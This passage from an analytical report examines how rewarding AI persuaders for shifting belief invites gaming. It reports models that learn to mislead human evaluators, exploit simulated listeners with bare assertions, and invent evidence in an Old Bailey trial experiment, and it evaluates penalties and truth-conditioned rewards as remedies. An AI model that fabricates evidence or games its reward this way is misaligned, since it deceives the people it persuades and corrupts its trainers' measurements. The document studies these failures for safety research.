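The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows wrong answers becoming more convincing. People made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), so they were not trying less hard.

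The evaluators' comments explain some of this. Before training, the Llama model sometimes switched answers partway through its argument, which made its errors obvious. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

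The reward in these experiments depended on approval of the model's answer, not on whether the answer was true or whether anyone's belief changed. A truth-conditioned reward would have given no credit for a wrong answer that people accepted, removing the incentive behind the table's last row. It would still have given a correct answer with a misleading argument as much credit as before.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues tried rewarding only correctness. On a sample of 160 questions per task, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. People also accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after the ordinary training. On questions about passages, the reward did not encourage better explanations, and readers often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. On programming tasks, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.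 People can run a program to see that it works, but an answer about a passage needs an argument. Claims about colds and antibiotics are more like the answers about passages. The study did not test a reward for being both right and convincing, which Kirchner and colleagues had tried in arithmetic.

The study's payments also show how easily a trainer can spoil a measurement of belief. For each program, people received $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure" or a mistake at 75%, and $1 for a mistake with full confidence. Someone who was 55% sure would earn $5.40 on average by claiming certainty, $3.10 by reporting 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they caution readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. A trainer who needs m1 to be a probability would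 have to pay listeners according to the Brier score. This is possible with truth labels because they provide a right answer to score against, which Moore and colleagues did not have for their statements of opinion.

### Training past the peak

A measure can be useful early in training and harmful later. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgment, trained other reward models on its ratings, and optimized against those. Scores from the trained models kept rising, while scores from the original model rose at first and then fell. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained on a weak judge's verdicts showed the same pattern, with its share of correct answers rising and then falling.

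A word limit is enough to cause this. Suppose a chatbot can write at most 300 words to the woman with the cold. Every 100 words of explanation raise both her belief and a simulated listener's belief by 0.15, while every 100 words of trickery raise the simulated listener's belief by 0.20 and leave hers unchanged.

| Words of explanation | Words of trickery | Measured shift | Her real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
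| 300 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 300 | 0.60 | 0 |

A model that starts out writing 300 words of padding would first learn to explain, which works better, so the measured and real shifts in belief would both rise. Once it learned to game the measure, the measured shift would keep rising while the real one fell.

In mathematics, a trainer with an answer key can see the decline as a fall in accuracy and stop. Truth labels don't reveal the decline here, because the chatbot's conclusion, that antibiotics do not cure colds, and its truth-conditioned reward are both correct in every row of the table. The trainer would have to ask real people to detect the problem.

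### How simulated listeners compare with each other

If a persuader has only learned the quirks of one simulated listener, its training should not help it persuade another. Cheng and You tested their small Llama persuader on the listener it had trained against and on two listeners from other developers. The figures are average movements toward the target position over three rounds, on a seven-point scale.

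| Listener | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement carried over, which suggests that the persuader had learned more than one model's weaknesses. But the three listeners are of similar size and may share weaknesses that people do not have. The listener also mattered more than the training. An untrained persuader moved Mistral more than three times as much as the trained one moved Llama. A model's persuasiveness score therefore means little unless the listener is named.

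Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read 149 conversations between models and judge whether the listener had changed its position in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. On the whole, the participants judged that it had, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves.

Liu and colleagues measure the simulated listener's reaction from its word probabilities instead of asking it for a number. After each turn, their program copies the conversation and adds three yes/no questions to the copy: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. For each question, the program takes the probability the listener gives to "yes" as its next word and subtracts the probability of "no", without having it answer. It then discards the copy so that the questions don't affect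 what either side says later.

The method takes little compute and has little random noise, but the persuader can still game it. The listener's probabilities depend on text that the persuader wrote, so any wording that raises the probability of "yes" earns reward. The questions also don't fully measure belief, because one asks for an opinion of the persuader's technique and none asks how likely a claim is to be true.

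In their own results, doubling the weight on the readings, relative to the listener's final decision, cut full acceptance from 52.5% to 30.0%, no better than training on the final result alone. Yet the readings rose just as far as with the lower weight. The model had learned to make the simulated listener more receptive without getting it to agree.

Liu and colleagues also tested the persuader on listeners it had not trained against. In 60 test scenarios, it won full acceptance in 52% with its training listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With each listener, it beat the untrained persuaders it was compared with. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the skill would transfer to people.

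### How simulated listeners compare with people

Moore and colleagues compared simulated listeners with real ones. The first simulated listener was a language model told to play a person with a given starting belief. The second was also given a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third was a program that kept a small network of linked beliefs, in which a stronger belief that short videos reduce attention spans strengthens the belief that social media are making people stupid. A language model split each message into separate points, and fixed rules then raised or lowered the related beliefs.

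The three simulated listeners looked equally good on ordinary conversations. The researchers matched each one to a real participant's starting beliefs and compared their final beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the belief network, 0.145 for each of the two language models, and 0.151 for another human participant with similar starting beliefs. The comparison covered one statement and 76 people, and the researchers call it a pilot.

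The three listeners responded very differently when the persuader stopped making arguments. In one test, a program only repeated at every turn that the statement was true, or that it was false. The belief network moved less than it did when GPT-5 argued with it, while the two language models moved more. One listener that began at 0.03 stayed there through GPT-5's arguments but jumped to 0.92 after the bare assertions. When six persuaders competed across 27 statements, the program came second with the plain listener, ahead of several leading commercial models, first with the listener that had the description, and last with the belief network.

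This is a serious warning for anyone validating a proxy judge for training. The plain listener predicted people's beliefs about as well as another person could, but only when the messages were of the usual kind. Reinforcement learning would go beyond those messages, and would probably find the one-sentence assertion quickly because the assertion is short and earns a high reward.

The plain listener was also easier to move in some directions than others. The listener that had the description went from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but a matching listener that began at 0.99 did not move when GPT-5 argued the opposite. This kind of bias would distort a truth-conditioned reward, because the persuader would earn a lot when the truth lay on the side the listener was biased toward and almost nothing when it lay on the other, however good its arguments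 were.

A language model's knowledge may also distort the measure. A model playing a woman who thinks antibiotics cure colds was trained on a great deal of medical text, so it may accept the correct answer more easily than she would. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence of this from multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. GPT-4o answered 55.9% correctly on its own. After three rounds of persuasion toward the right answer, it abandoned 85% of its wrong answers, and after three rounds toward a wrong one, it abandoned 51% of its right answers. Model listeners thus seem to favor the truth somewhat, but not reliably. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also describes models giving up correct beliefs under sustained persuasion.

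Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, try to make listeners more human by giving them equations from research on how people revise beliefs. One of these, Grether's model, starts from the odds on a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

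The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With α and β both equal to 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard law for revising probabilities. Someone with a β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and someone with a β above 1 overreacts. If the woman starts at 0.3 and hears evidence with a strength of 5, she should move to 0.68 under Bayes' rule. With β = 0.5 she reaches only 0.49, and with β = 2 she reaches 0.91.

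Large models could follow such equations from instructions alone, but small ones could not. Reinforcement learning cut the small models' error by 26.5% on settings of the equations they had not trained on. Persuaders trained against a mixture of these listeners changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

In principle, this kind of equation gives no reward for a confident tone, because only the strength of the evidence enters it. But a language model has to judge that strength from the text, and an invented clinical trial would look like strong evidence. Human participants checked whether the evidence from trials had the right strength labels, but people's own beliefs were not tested against the equations in these conversations. The listeners therefore follow the equations, but they only presumably respond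 as people would.

### Several judges, fresh people and retraining

One remedy is to measure belief with several judges. If a trick works on only one of five judges, averaging their readings cuts its reward to a fifth, and rewarding only the smallest of the five shifts cuts it to nothing. A trick that works on all five gets the same reward as before. Wei and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that found, in the words of its title, that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

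Averaging across listeners also requires care, because some move much more easily than others. In the experiment by Cheng and You, Mistral would account for about 59% of the trained persuader's total improvement across the three listeners. A trainer would have to put the shifts on a common scale first, or the persuader would mostly learn to move the judge that is easiest to move. Judges of different kinds, such as a language model and a belief network, should help more than several similar models. But building a belief network for every claim takes a lot of work, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

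Before training, a trainer can screen judges with little effort by repeating the test with bare assertions. A judge whose belief shifts as much for "this claim is true" as for a real argument should not be used to set rewards. During training, the trainer can repeat the test with the persuader's messages, replacing the evidence with irrelevant facts while keeping the tone and length. Any shift that remains is an estimate of t.

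New tests on people show whether the shift measured by the judge is real. They are too expensive to run for every attempt, but a trainer could run one every so often and stop training when the shift in people no longer rises along with the judge's measure. Suppose shifts vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an average shift of 0.05 and one of 0.10, the trainer would need about 390 people for each version of the persuader. Asking the same people again a month later would measure lasting belief, and their answers could be used to train the next reward model to reward the persuader for beliefs expected to last.

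The experiments by Wen and colleagues show the limits of such checks. Their evaluators were fresh, careful and paid for accuracy, and the trained models still misled them. A check with people would expose a persuader that had learned to impersonate the judge, because people would not respond, but it would miss one that had learned to flatter, because people's beliefs would move. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the evaluators' verdicts with an answer key, including verdicts on wrong answers. A trainer who tests people only with true claims would see their beliefs move toward the truth and would notice no problem.

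The trainer can also retrain the judge as the persuader changes, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifier. They could use an answer key because the verifier's task was to be right. But an answer key cannot teach a simulated listener to react as the woman would, so keeping the listener accurate requires new answers from people who have read the persuader's latest messages.

Retraining the listener on truth labels anyway would make it harder to fool than the people it represents, so its shifts in belief would no longer predict theirs. It might still be the better source of reward, because a confident tone would sway it less. In arithmetic, solutions written for a label-trained verifier also remained easy for people to check. The trainer could reward the persuader for moving this listener and use real people only to confirm that the same arguments still move them.

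## True conclusions argued with false evidence

A perfect measure of belief would still leave a problem, because an invented statistic can move someone toward the truth.

### A true claim and an invented number

Suppose a 70-year-old man is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine that prevents about 40% of hospital stays for flu. He gives the true claim "the vaccine lowers my risk of going to hospital with flu" a probability of 0.4. If the chatbot tells him the 40% figure, his belief rises to 0.6. If it instead invents a trial of 40,000 pensioners that found 97% protection, his belief rises to 0.8. The signed-shift rule gives the honest message a reward of 0.20 and the invented one 0.40. The Brier rule gives them 0.20 and 0.32.

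An argument can have a false conclusion, use false supporting claims, or push the listener into a belief without letting them weigh the reasons. Each of these failures can occur without the others.

| What the chatbot tells him | Conclusion | Supporting claims | His judgment | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine prevents about 40% of hospital stays | True | True | He weighs real evidence | +0.20 |
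| A trial of 40,000 pensioners found 97% protection | True | False | He weighs invented evidence | +0.40 |
| His belief should now be above 0.9, and only a fool would wait | True | None | He gives in to pressure | +0.10 |
| Two neighbors caught flu after the injection, so it does not work | False | True | He weighs real but unrepresentative evidence | −0.20 |

The truth label penalizes only the last message. Of the other three, the invention pays best.

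### The case for accepting it

A defender of the reward would first point to the man's decision, since the vaccine protects him equally well whether he thinks it prevents 40% of hospital stays or 97%. The defender could add that labeling one conclusion takes much less work than checking every claim a persuader makes in arguing for it. Doctors and teachers also simplify all the time to help people act sensibly.

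Honesty can also reduce the number of people who act. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments in which Michael Bang Petersen's research group tested COVID-19 vaccine messages on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to accept it. A trainer who cares only about vaccination might therefore tolerate some dishonesty.

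A lie can even leave someone better informed. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, give the example of a seller who falsely says that a small house is big. The buyer cares most about having many bedrooms, and the lie leads her to infer, correctly, that the house probably has them. Their test conversations also include a nutritionist advising a reluctant patient, where they expect "subtle white lies" told for the patient's good.

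This defense works best when a person makes one decision, once, and it depends on one claim.

### What the invented number costs

The man now believes that the vaccine prevents 97% of hospital stays. If he gets a fever in January, he is more likely than someone who believed the 40% figure to rule out flu and put off calling a doctor. He may also repeat the number to his wife. The trainer measures none of this, because the label covers only the claim that the vaccine lowers his risk.

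Someone persuaded by false evidence may also find out that it was false. In Petersen's experiments, openness lowered vaccine acceptance but raised trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. A 2021 randomized trial in the UK, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, compared messages designed to persuade people to take a COVID-19 vaccine with versions that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced versions just as trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, from whom a persuader has the most to gain, trusted them slightly more.

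*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, and its results suggest that lost trust can spread to other subjects. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. The survey relied on people's explanations of their own attitudes and left out everyone the same messages had reassured, so it cannot show the overall effect. None of the three studies tested invented statistics, which would presumably do more damage than vagueness if discovered.

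Training on single conversations doesn't count this loss. Suppose the man asks the chatbot ten health questions over several years. An honest answer moves him by 0.20 each time and an invented one by 0.40, until he discovers an invention and stops believing anything the chatbot tells him. Ten honest answers add up to 2.0, and inventing earns more if his chance of discovering each invention is below about 17%. His chance is probably that low, since listeners in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when a chatbot's claims were inaccurate. But training would favor the invented answer even if the chance were higher, because each attempt has a new listener and the reward counts only the first 0.40.

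The other problem is that the model can get into the habit of fabricating evidence. A model that has learned to invent a trial to support one true claim can invent one for any claim. The Old Bailey experiment shows how quickly such a habit can form.

### What the Old Bailey prosecutor learned to invent

Wei and colleagues chose historical trials because each one came with a fixed, numbered list of evidence. In open conversation, a prosecutor might mention a real fact that the researchers did not know. In these trials, any witness, document, date or object that was not on the list or in the charge counted as a fabrication. They trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

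The prosecutors were language models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained against two kinds of juror. The neutral juror began with a belief of 0.5 in the defendant's guilt. The stubborn juror began at 0.1 and was instructed to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments. After 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor fabricated at least one claim in 73% of its trials before the neutral juror and in nearly all of its trials before the stubborn one. Fabricated claims per trial before the stubborn juror rose from about one to more than six.

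One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed, and both men had denied seeing the bag. After the first speech, the juror's belief was 0.45. In its reasoning before the second speech, the prosecutor noted that it had no confession and no witness to the theft. It then presented a note in one defendant's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and a surveillance video from a public house. The court records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

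The larger prosecutor invented evidence even when it had little left to gain. In a forgery case, the defendant had admitted in a letter that the documents were not genuine, and the juror's belief had reached 0.92. The prosecutor still invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession, and numbered them as the next items on the evidence list.

The set-up probably rewarded inventing evidence more than a real jury would, because the researchers told both jurors that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back but that whatever it revealed was "always true". A sceptical juror with that instruction will discount rhetoric but accept a forged note. Model jurors may also be unusually easy to impress with official-sounding evidence. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models' judgments of when an argument changes someone's mind and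 human results. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

The researchers also instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented and told it that wrongful convictions would count against it, but the reward included neither condition.

The models also invented claims outside the courtroom. Wei and colleagues tested them on two tasks from Abdulhai and colleagues, in which a seller persuades a buyer to visit a house and a nutritionist persuades a patient to adopt healthier habits. Both models invented substantially more claims than before training, though neither had trained on these tasks, and the larger model's count more than doubled. The nutritionist result comes from only 28 scenarios built on the same five facts.

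### Whether the prosecutor knew

A model that invents a clinical trial to persuade someone may know that the trial does not exist, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or it may not know, which they call hallucination. The difference affects the remedy, because a model can only refrain from false claims that it recognizes as false.

To distinguish deception from hallucination, the researchers collected fabricated claims from the prosecutors at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the same models whether each claim was true. They asked in two ways. In one, the model judged the claim from the case and the evidence list, with nobody to persuade. In the other, it reread the trial up to the moment before it had made the claim, and the judge then interrupted with the question and required a truthful answer. A model that called its own invention false could tell it was untrue and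 had probably deceived the juror, while one that called it true had probably hallucinated.

Training made the prosecutor's invented claims easier to recognize as false, which fits the surveillance video. But it also made the prosecutor worse at recognizing them, with later models making more mistakes on the same claims. The models made more mistakes in the courtroom version than in the direct one.

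Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was not deliberate. The test cannot exactly separate deliberate inventions from accidental ones, because a model might recognize a false claim when asked but not have checked it while writing a speech. The courtroom result suggests that testing a persuader's honesty by questioning it calmly afterwards can be misleading, since its answers may show better judgment than it used during the argument.

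### Four remedies

Wei and colleagues tried four remedies with the stubborn juror and counted how many of 11 "misaligned" strategies appeared in each trial. Four of the strategies distort the facts, such as giving false information or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as making threats or telling the juror what to believe.

The simplest remedy was to guide the prosecutor with definitions of the 11 forbidden strategies and 31 permitted ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger.

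Next they added clean demonstrations, 614 transcripts in which the auditing model had found no misaligned strategy. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, reduced misaligned strategies by 45.1% and 16.4%, while those from the untrained version of the prosecutor reduced them by 19.2% and 27.2%. When the researchers then trained the models on belief shift alone, most of the improvement soon disappeared, although the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved.

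One transcript shows how little the guidance restrained the prosecutor. Before its last speech in an assault case, it listed the permitted strategies it would use and promised to make no false claims. It then described a threatening letter that was not in the evidence, gave the letter a date, and claimed that someone had checked it against estate records.

The third remedy subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a trial. The researchers combined this penalty with the guidance and trained for 200 steps. For comparison, the first row of the table shows the original training, without guidance or penalty.

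| Training | Misaligned strategies, smaller model | Belief shift, smaller model | Misaligned strategies, larger model | Belief shift, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | Up more than 25% | +76% | Up more than 25% | +132% |
| Penalty | −56.7% | +27.3% | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | +31.0% | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty greatly reduced how much persuasiveness the prosecutors gained, though they still became more persuasive than before training. The rows started from models with different prompts and preparation, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Demonstrations helped far more with the penalty than without it, probably because they gave the prosecutors honest methods to use once dishonest ones stopped earning reward. Wei and colleagues judge the penalty and demonstrations together to be about as good a compromise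 as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 achieve. The pattern also held with a different model as juror.

A penalized prosecutor argued the case of the sailor's clothes again, using only the constable's discovery, the men's denials and a remark one of them had made on arrest. The juror's belief rose from 0.1 to 0.35 after the first speech and to 0.82 after the second, so the forged note had not been necessary.

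But the penalty applies only once for each kind of strategy, no matter how often the prosecutor uses it, so inventing a second or third witness doesn't increase the penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would fix this, and the auditor already counted those claims. The auditor also seems reliable on this task. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 trials, although they saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the figure.

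The last remedy trained the prosecutor to recognize fabrications while still rewarding it for shifting beliefs. The prosecutor judged four kinds of statement: its own past fabrications, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and reworded real evidence. The altered and reworded versions kept it from relying on length or style. Its accuracy became nearly perfect, but it used almost as many misaligned strategies per trial as before.

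Detection alone did not help because the reward had not changed. Fabrications still persuaded the juror, so the prosecutor had no reason to leave out the ones it recognized. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the model much better at detecting fabrications, so a model can evidently learn to avoid a kind of sentence without learning to judge whether it is true.

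### What a truth condition would change

None of these rewards depended on whether the conclusion was true. The Old Bailey records include verdicts, but Cheng and colleagues, who built the dataset, define the prosecution's aim as conviction "regardless of the true state". As with tricks that exploit a judge, rewarding only convictions of guilty defendants would not have reduced the prosecutor's incentive to invent evidence against them.

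The gain from fabricating is the shift from the best invented argument minus the shift from the best honest one. It is largest when honest arguments achieve little, so the condition leaves the strongest incentive to fabricate when a truth is hard to argue for. A claim can be hard to argue for because the evidence is technical, the listener distrusts the source, or the model does not know the evidence. Consistent with this, fabrication was more common against the juror who was harder to convince.

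It is plausible that true claims usually have more real evidence behind them, and that a persuader that argues only for the truth would therefore need to invent less than a prosecutor who must convict everyone. The second trial of the sailor's case supports this. But in the forgery case, the inventions continued even though the evidence was strong and the juror was nearly convinced. Training had made fabrication a general habit, so it appeared even where honesty would have done nearly as well.

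The 0.3 penalty helps, but how much depends on the claim and the auditor. In this table, invented evidence moves the listener by 0.40 regardless of the claim. The middle row shows the case of the man with the vaccine.

| How hard the truth is to argue | Honest argument | Invention, no penalty | Invention, always caught | Invention, caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
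| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If the auditor catches every invention, the persuader would probably be honest with the man but still invent evidence for the hardest claims. If the auditor catches half, the persuader would probably invent evidence for all but the easy claims. With a perfect auditor, a penalty larger than any possible shift in belief would solve this. With an imperfect one, that penalty would also punish many honest arguments by mistake, and the persuader might learn to avoid giving specific evidence.

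Auditors will catch fewer fabrications outside a courtroom. The Old Bailey auditor had a complete list of the evidence, while a chatbot discussing vaccines can draw on the whole medical literature, and nobody can quickly prove that a clinical trial of 40,000 pensioners never took place. A trainer could make the auditor's job manageable by giving the persuader a file of sources for each claim and counting any evidence from elsewhere as a fabrication, though the persuader would lose some good arguments.

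### Rewarding every belief the listener forms

A trainer can measure more of what the listener ends up believing, instead of checking what the persuader says. Abdulhai and colleagues do this with a measure they call belief misalignment. In their house-showing task, the seller knows five facts, such as whether the house has a garage. A language model estimates what the buyer believes about each fact before and after the conversation. Belief misalignment is the change in the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts, divided by the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means that the seller left the buyer further from the truth.

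With one fact and one message, belief misalignment is the signed-shift reward with its sign reversed. If the buyer's belief in a true fact rises from 0.3 to 0.7, its distance from the truth falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the score is −0.4. Training a model to minimize belief misalignment therefore uses a truth-conditioned reward that covers several facts at once. This experiment's formula is the closest to the proposal's, although its aim was to reduce deception. Unlike the proposal, it used a simulated listener and five simple facts that the seller already had in its instructions.

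The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this measure, on success in getting the buyer to visit, or on both. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, with higher success and lower misalignment being better.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before the usual training to follow instructions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, after that training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
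| Llama 70B, told to be honest | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded only for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded only for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best version cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the ordinary instruction-following model. Its success at the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which the researchers do not consider a significant sacrifice. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the version rewarded only for success also scored 0.40. Telling a much larger model to be honest did not work, just as the guidance had not worked in the courtroom.

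Raw misalignment scores for houses generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before the researchers converted them. If the conversion was linear, a seller who left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score about 0.67. The ordinary model scored 0.49, so its buyers would usually have ended up somewhat closer to the truth, and training took them much closer.

This kind of reward could penalize the message that cites the invented vaccine trial. Suppose the trainer tracks the man's belief in three claims: the vaccine lowers his risk (true), it prevents nearly all hospital stays (false), and a trial of 40,000 pensioners took place (false). His credences start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The invented statistic raises them to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, so the total reward is 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.9. The honest message raises only the first credence and earns 0.2.

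The result depends on which beliefs the trainer tracks. If only the first is on the list, an invented trial again earns the higher reward. Nobody can list in advance every trial a persuader might make up, but a trainer could have an auditor extract the factual claims from each message, check them, and measure how far the listener believes the false ones. Adding up beliefs also allows trade-offs, so the seller who lied about the size of the house would earn a positive reward if the buyer's belief about bedrooms improved by more than her belief about size got worse. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connected facts out of their experiments because people would have found the conversations hard to rate.

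Tracking more beliefs also requires more labels, and a wrong label can make good advice look deceptive. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the scenario treats the claim that giving up all carbohydrates boosts energy as true, though the paper's own list of facts marks it false. The nutritionist tells the patient that a balanced diet usually supports energy better. The patient stops believing in the carbohydrate-free diet, and the measure scores the nutritionist as moderately deceptive.

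In other respects the measure agrees well with human judgment. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception, and belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. Belief misalignment can detect omissions that the count misses. In one conversation, a charity worker said nothing false but avoided mentioning that the charity had not yet helped the 100 children the donor assumed it had, and the donor's beliefs ended up further from the facts.

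Belief misalignment does not measure pressure, so a chatbot that bullied the man into an accurate belief about the vaccine would get a perfect score. The penalty on coercive strategies addresses some of this problem. In the courtroom it reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps because an auditor can recognize a threat without checking the record. But the 31 strategies that Wei and colleagues permit include setting a deadline for the decision, appealing to fear or guilt, and using small cues that influence people without their awareness. A persuader could use all of these on the man without making a false claim or being penalized.

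## Whether the skill stays on the side of truth

A truth-conditioned reward reinforces persuasion only toward true conclusions, but after training, anyone who can give the chatbot instructions can ask it to argue for a false one. A pill seller might tell it to convince customers that antibiotics cure colds. Whether the training helps him depends on whether the chatbot agrees and how well it argues.

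### Measuring truth advantage

Truth advantage is how much more a persuader moves belief when it argues for true claims than when it argues for false ones. A model that moves listeners by 0.20 on true claims and 0.15 on false ones has a truth advantage of 0.05. That figure alone doesn't show what training changed, because the model may have had this advantage before training. The designer needs to measure how much training increased the shift on true claims and subtract how much it increased the shift on false claims that a tester tells the model to defend.

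The figures below are invented. The last model is the baseline, a copy trained on the same claims without labels.

| Model | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After truth-conditioned training | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| After training without labels | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Truth-conditioned training raised the shift by 0.20 on true claims and by 0.10 on false ones, so truth advantage grew by 0.10. But the model now moves people toward falsehoods by 0.25 instead of 0.15, which makes it more useful to the pill seller than before. Judging by the baseline, the shift on false claims would have reached 0.35 without the labels. Designers should report the shift on false claims as well as the growth in truth advantage, because the growth alone hides the increase that matters for misuse.

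The comparison is fair only if listeners have as much room to move toward the false claims as toward the true ones. Testers can arrange this by recruiting people whose belief in the claim is near 0.5 and randomly choosing whether the model argues for the claim or its negation. The test combines four averages, each with its own sampling error, so it needs a large sample. If shifts vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.25, the test needs about 780 people in each of four groups, or about 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 change in truth advantage.

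### Refusing and arguing badly

The average shift on false claims can be low because the model refuses or because its arguments are weak. Suppose the trained model refuses 60% of requests to defend a falsehood, which produces no shift, and moves the remaining listeners by 0.40. Its average is 0.16, almost the same as the 0.15 it had before training. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the model's skill had not grown, when it had more than doubled and the model refused more often. Testers should therefore record both how often the model attempts the task and how far it moves people when it does.

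Whether it is enough for the model to be unwilling to argue for falsehoods depends on who controls it. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can watch for people who talk it out of refusing. Someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away, and then only the model's lack of skill would limit him. A tester can simulate this by briefly training the persuader to comply with all kinds of requests, then measuring how much it shifts people's beliefs on false claims. The original model and the baseline copy should get the same extra training, or the tester may mistake the effects of that training for those of the truth labels.

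### What listeners notice

Experiments with ordinary models show how much more persuasive they are when defending the truth than when defending falsehoods, before anyone trains them for this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers gave the adviser a right or wrong answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

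On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, this was a question the participant was unsure about, and the model was no more persuasive when it defended the right answer. In the first experiment, it won over 82% of people when it defended the wrong answer and 76% when it defended the right one, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants were about 90% confident of their answers, and being right helped advisers persuade them. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people when the advisers were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The human gap was not significantly larger than GPT-5's, so the experiment does not establish that truth helps only human persuaders.

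Confidence explains much of the pattern. When the researchers pooled 677 suitable conversations with models, the estimated truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage came mostly from people who already had the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their estimated chance of giving in to the model fell from 82% to 60%, while for people who began with the wrong answer it fell only from 83% to 77%. The model therefore contributed little to the advantage, because people's own knowledge protected them from falsehoods. A person who is unsure about antibiotics would have almost no such protection. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

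Some of the truth advantage came from models conceding when they were told to defend a wrong answer. They did so in 8.0% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right answer. Some wrong answers are hard to defend coherently. For example, one question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size. Models told to argue for day five instead of the correct answer, day nine, conceded 54% of the time. When the researchers left out concessions, the pooled truth advantage fell just below statistical significance. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. A model that follows instructions better may therefore have a smaller truth advantage.

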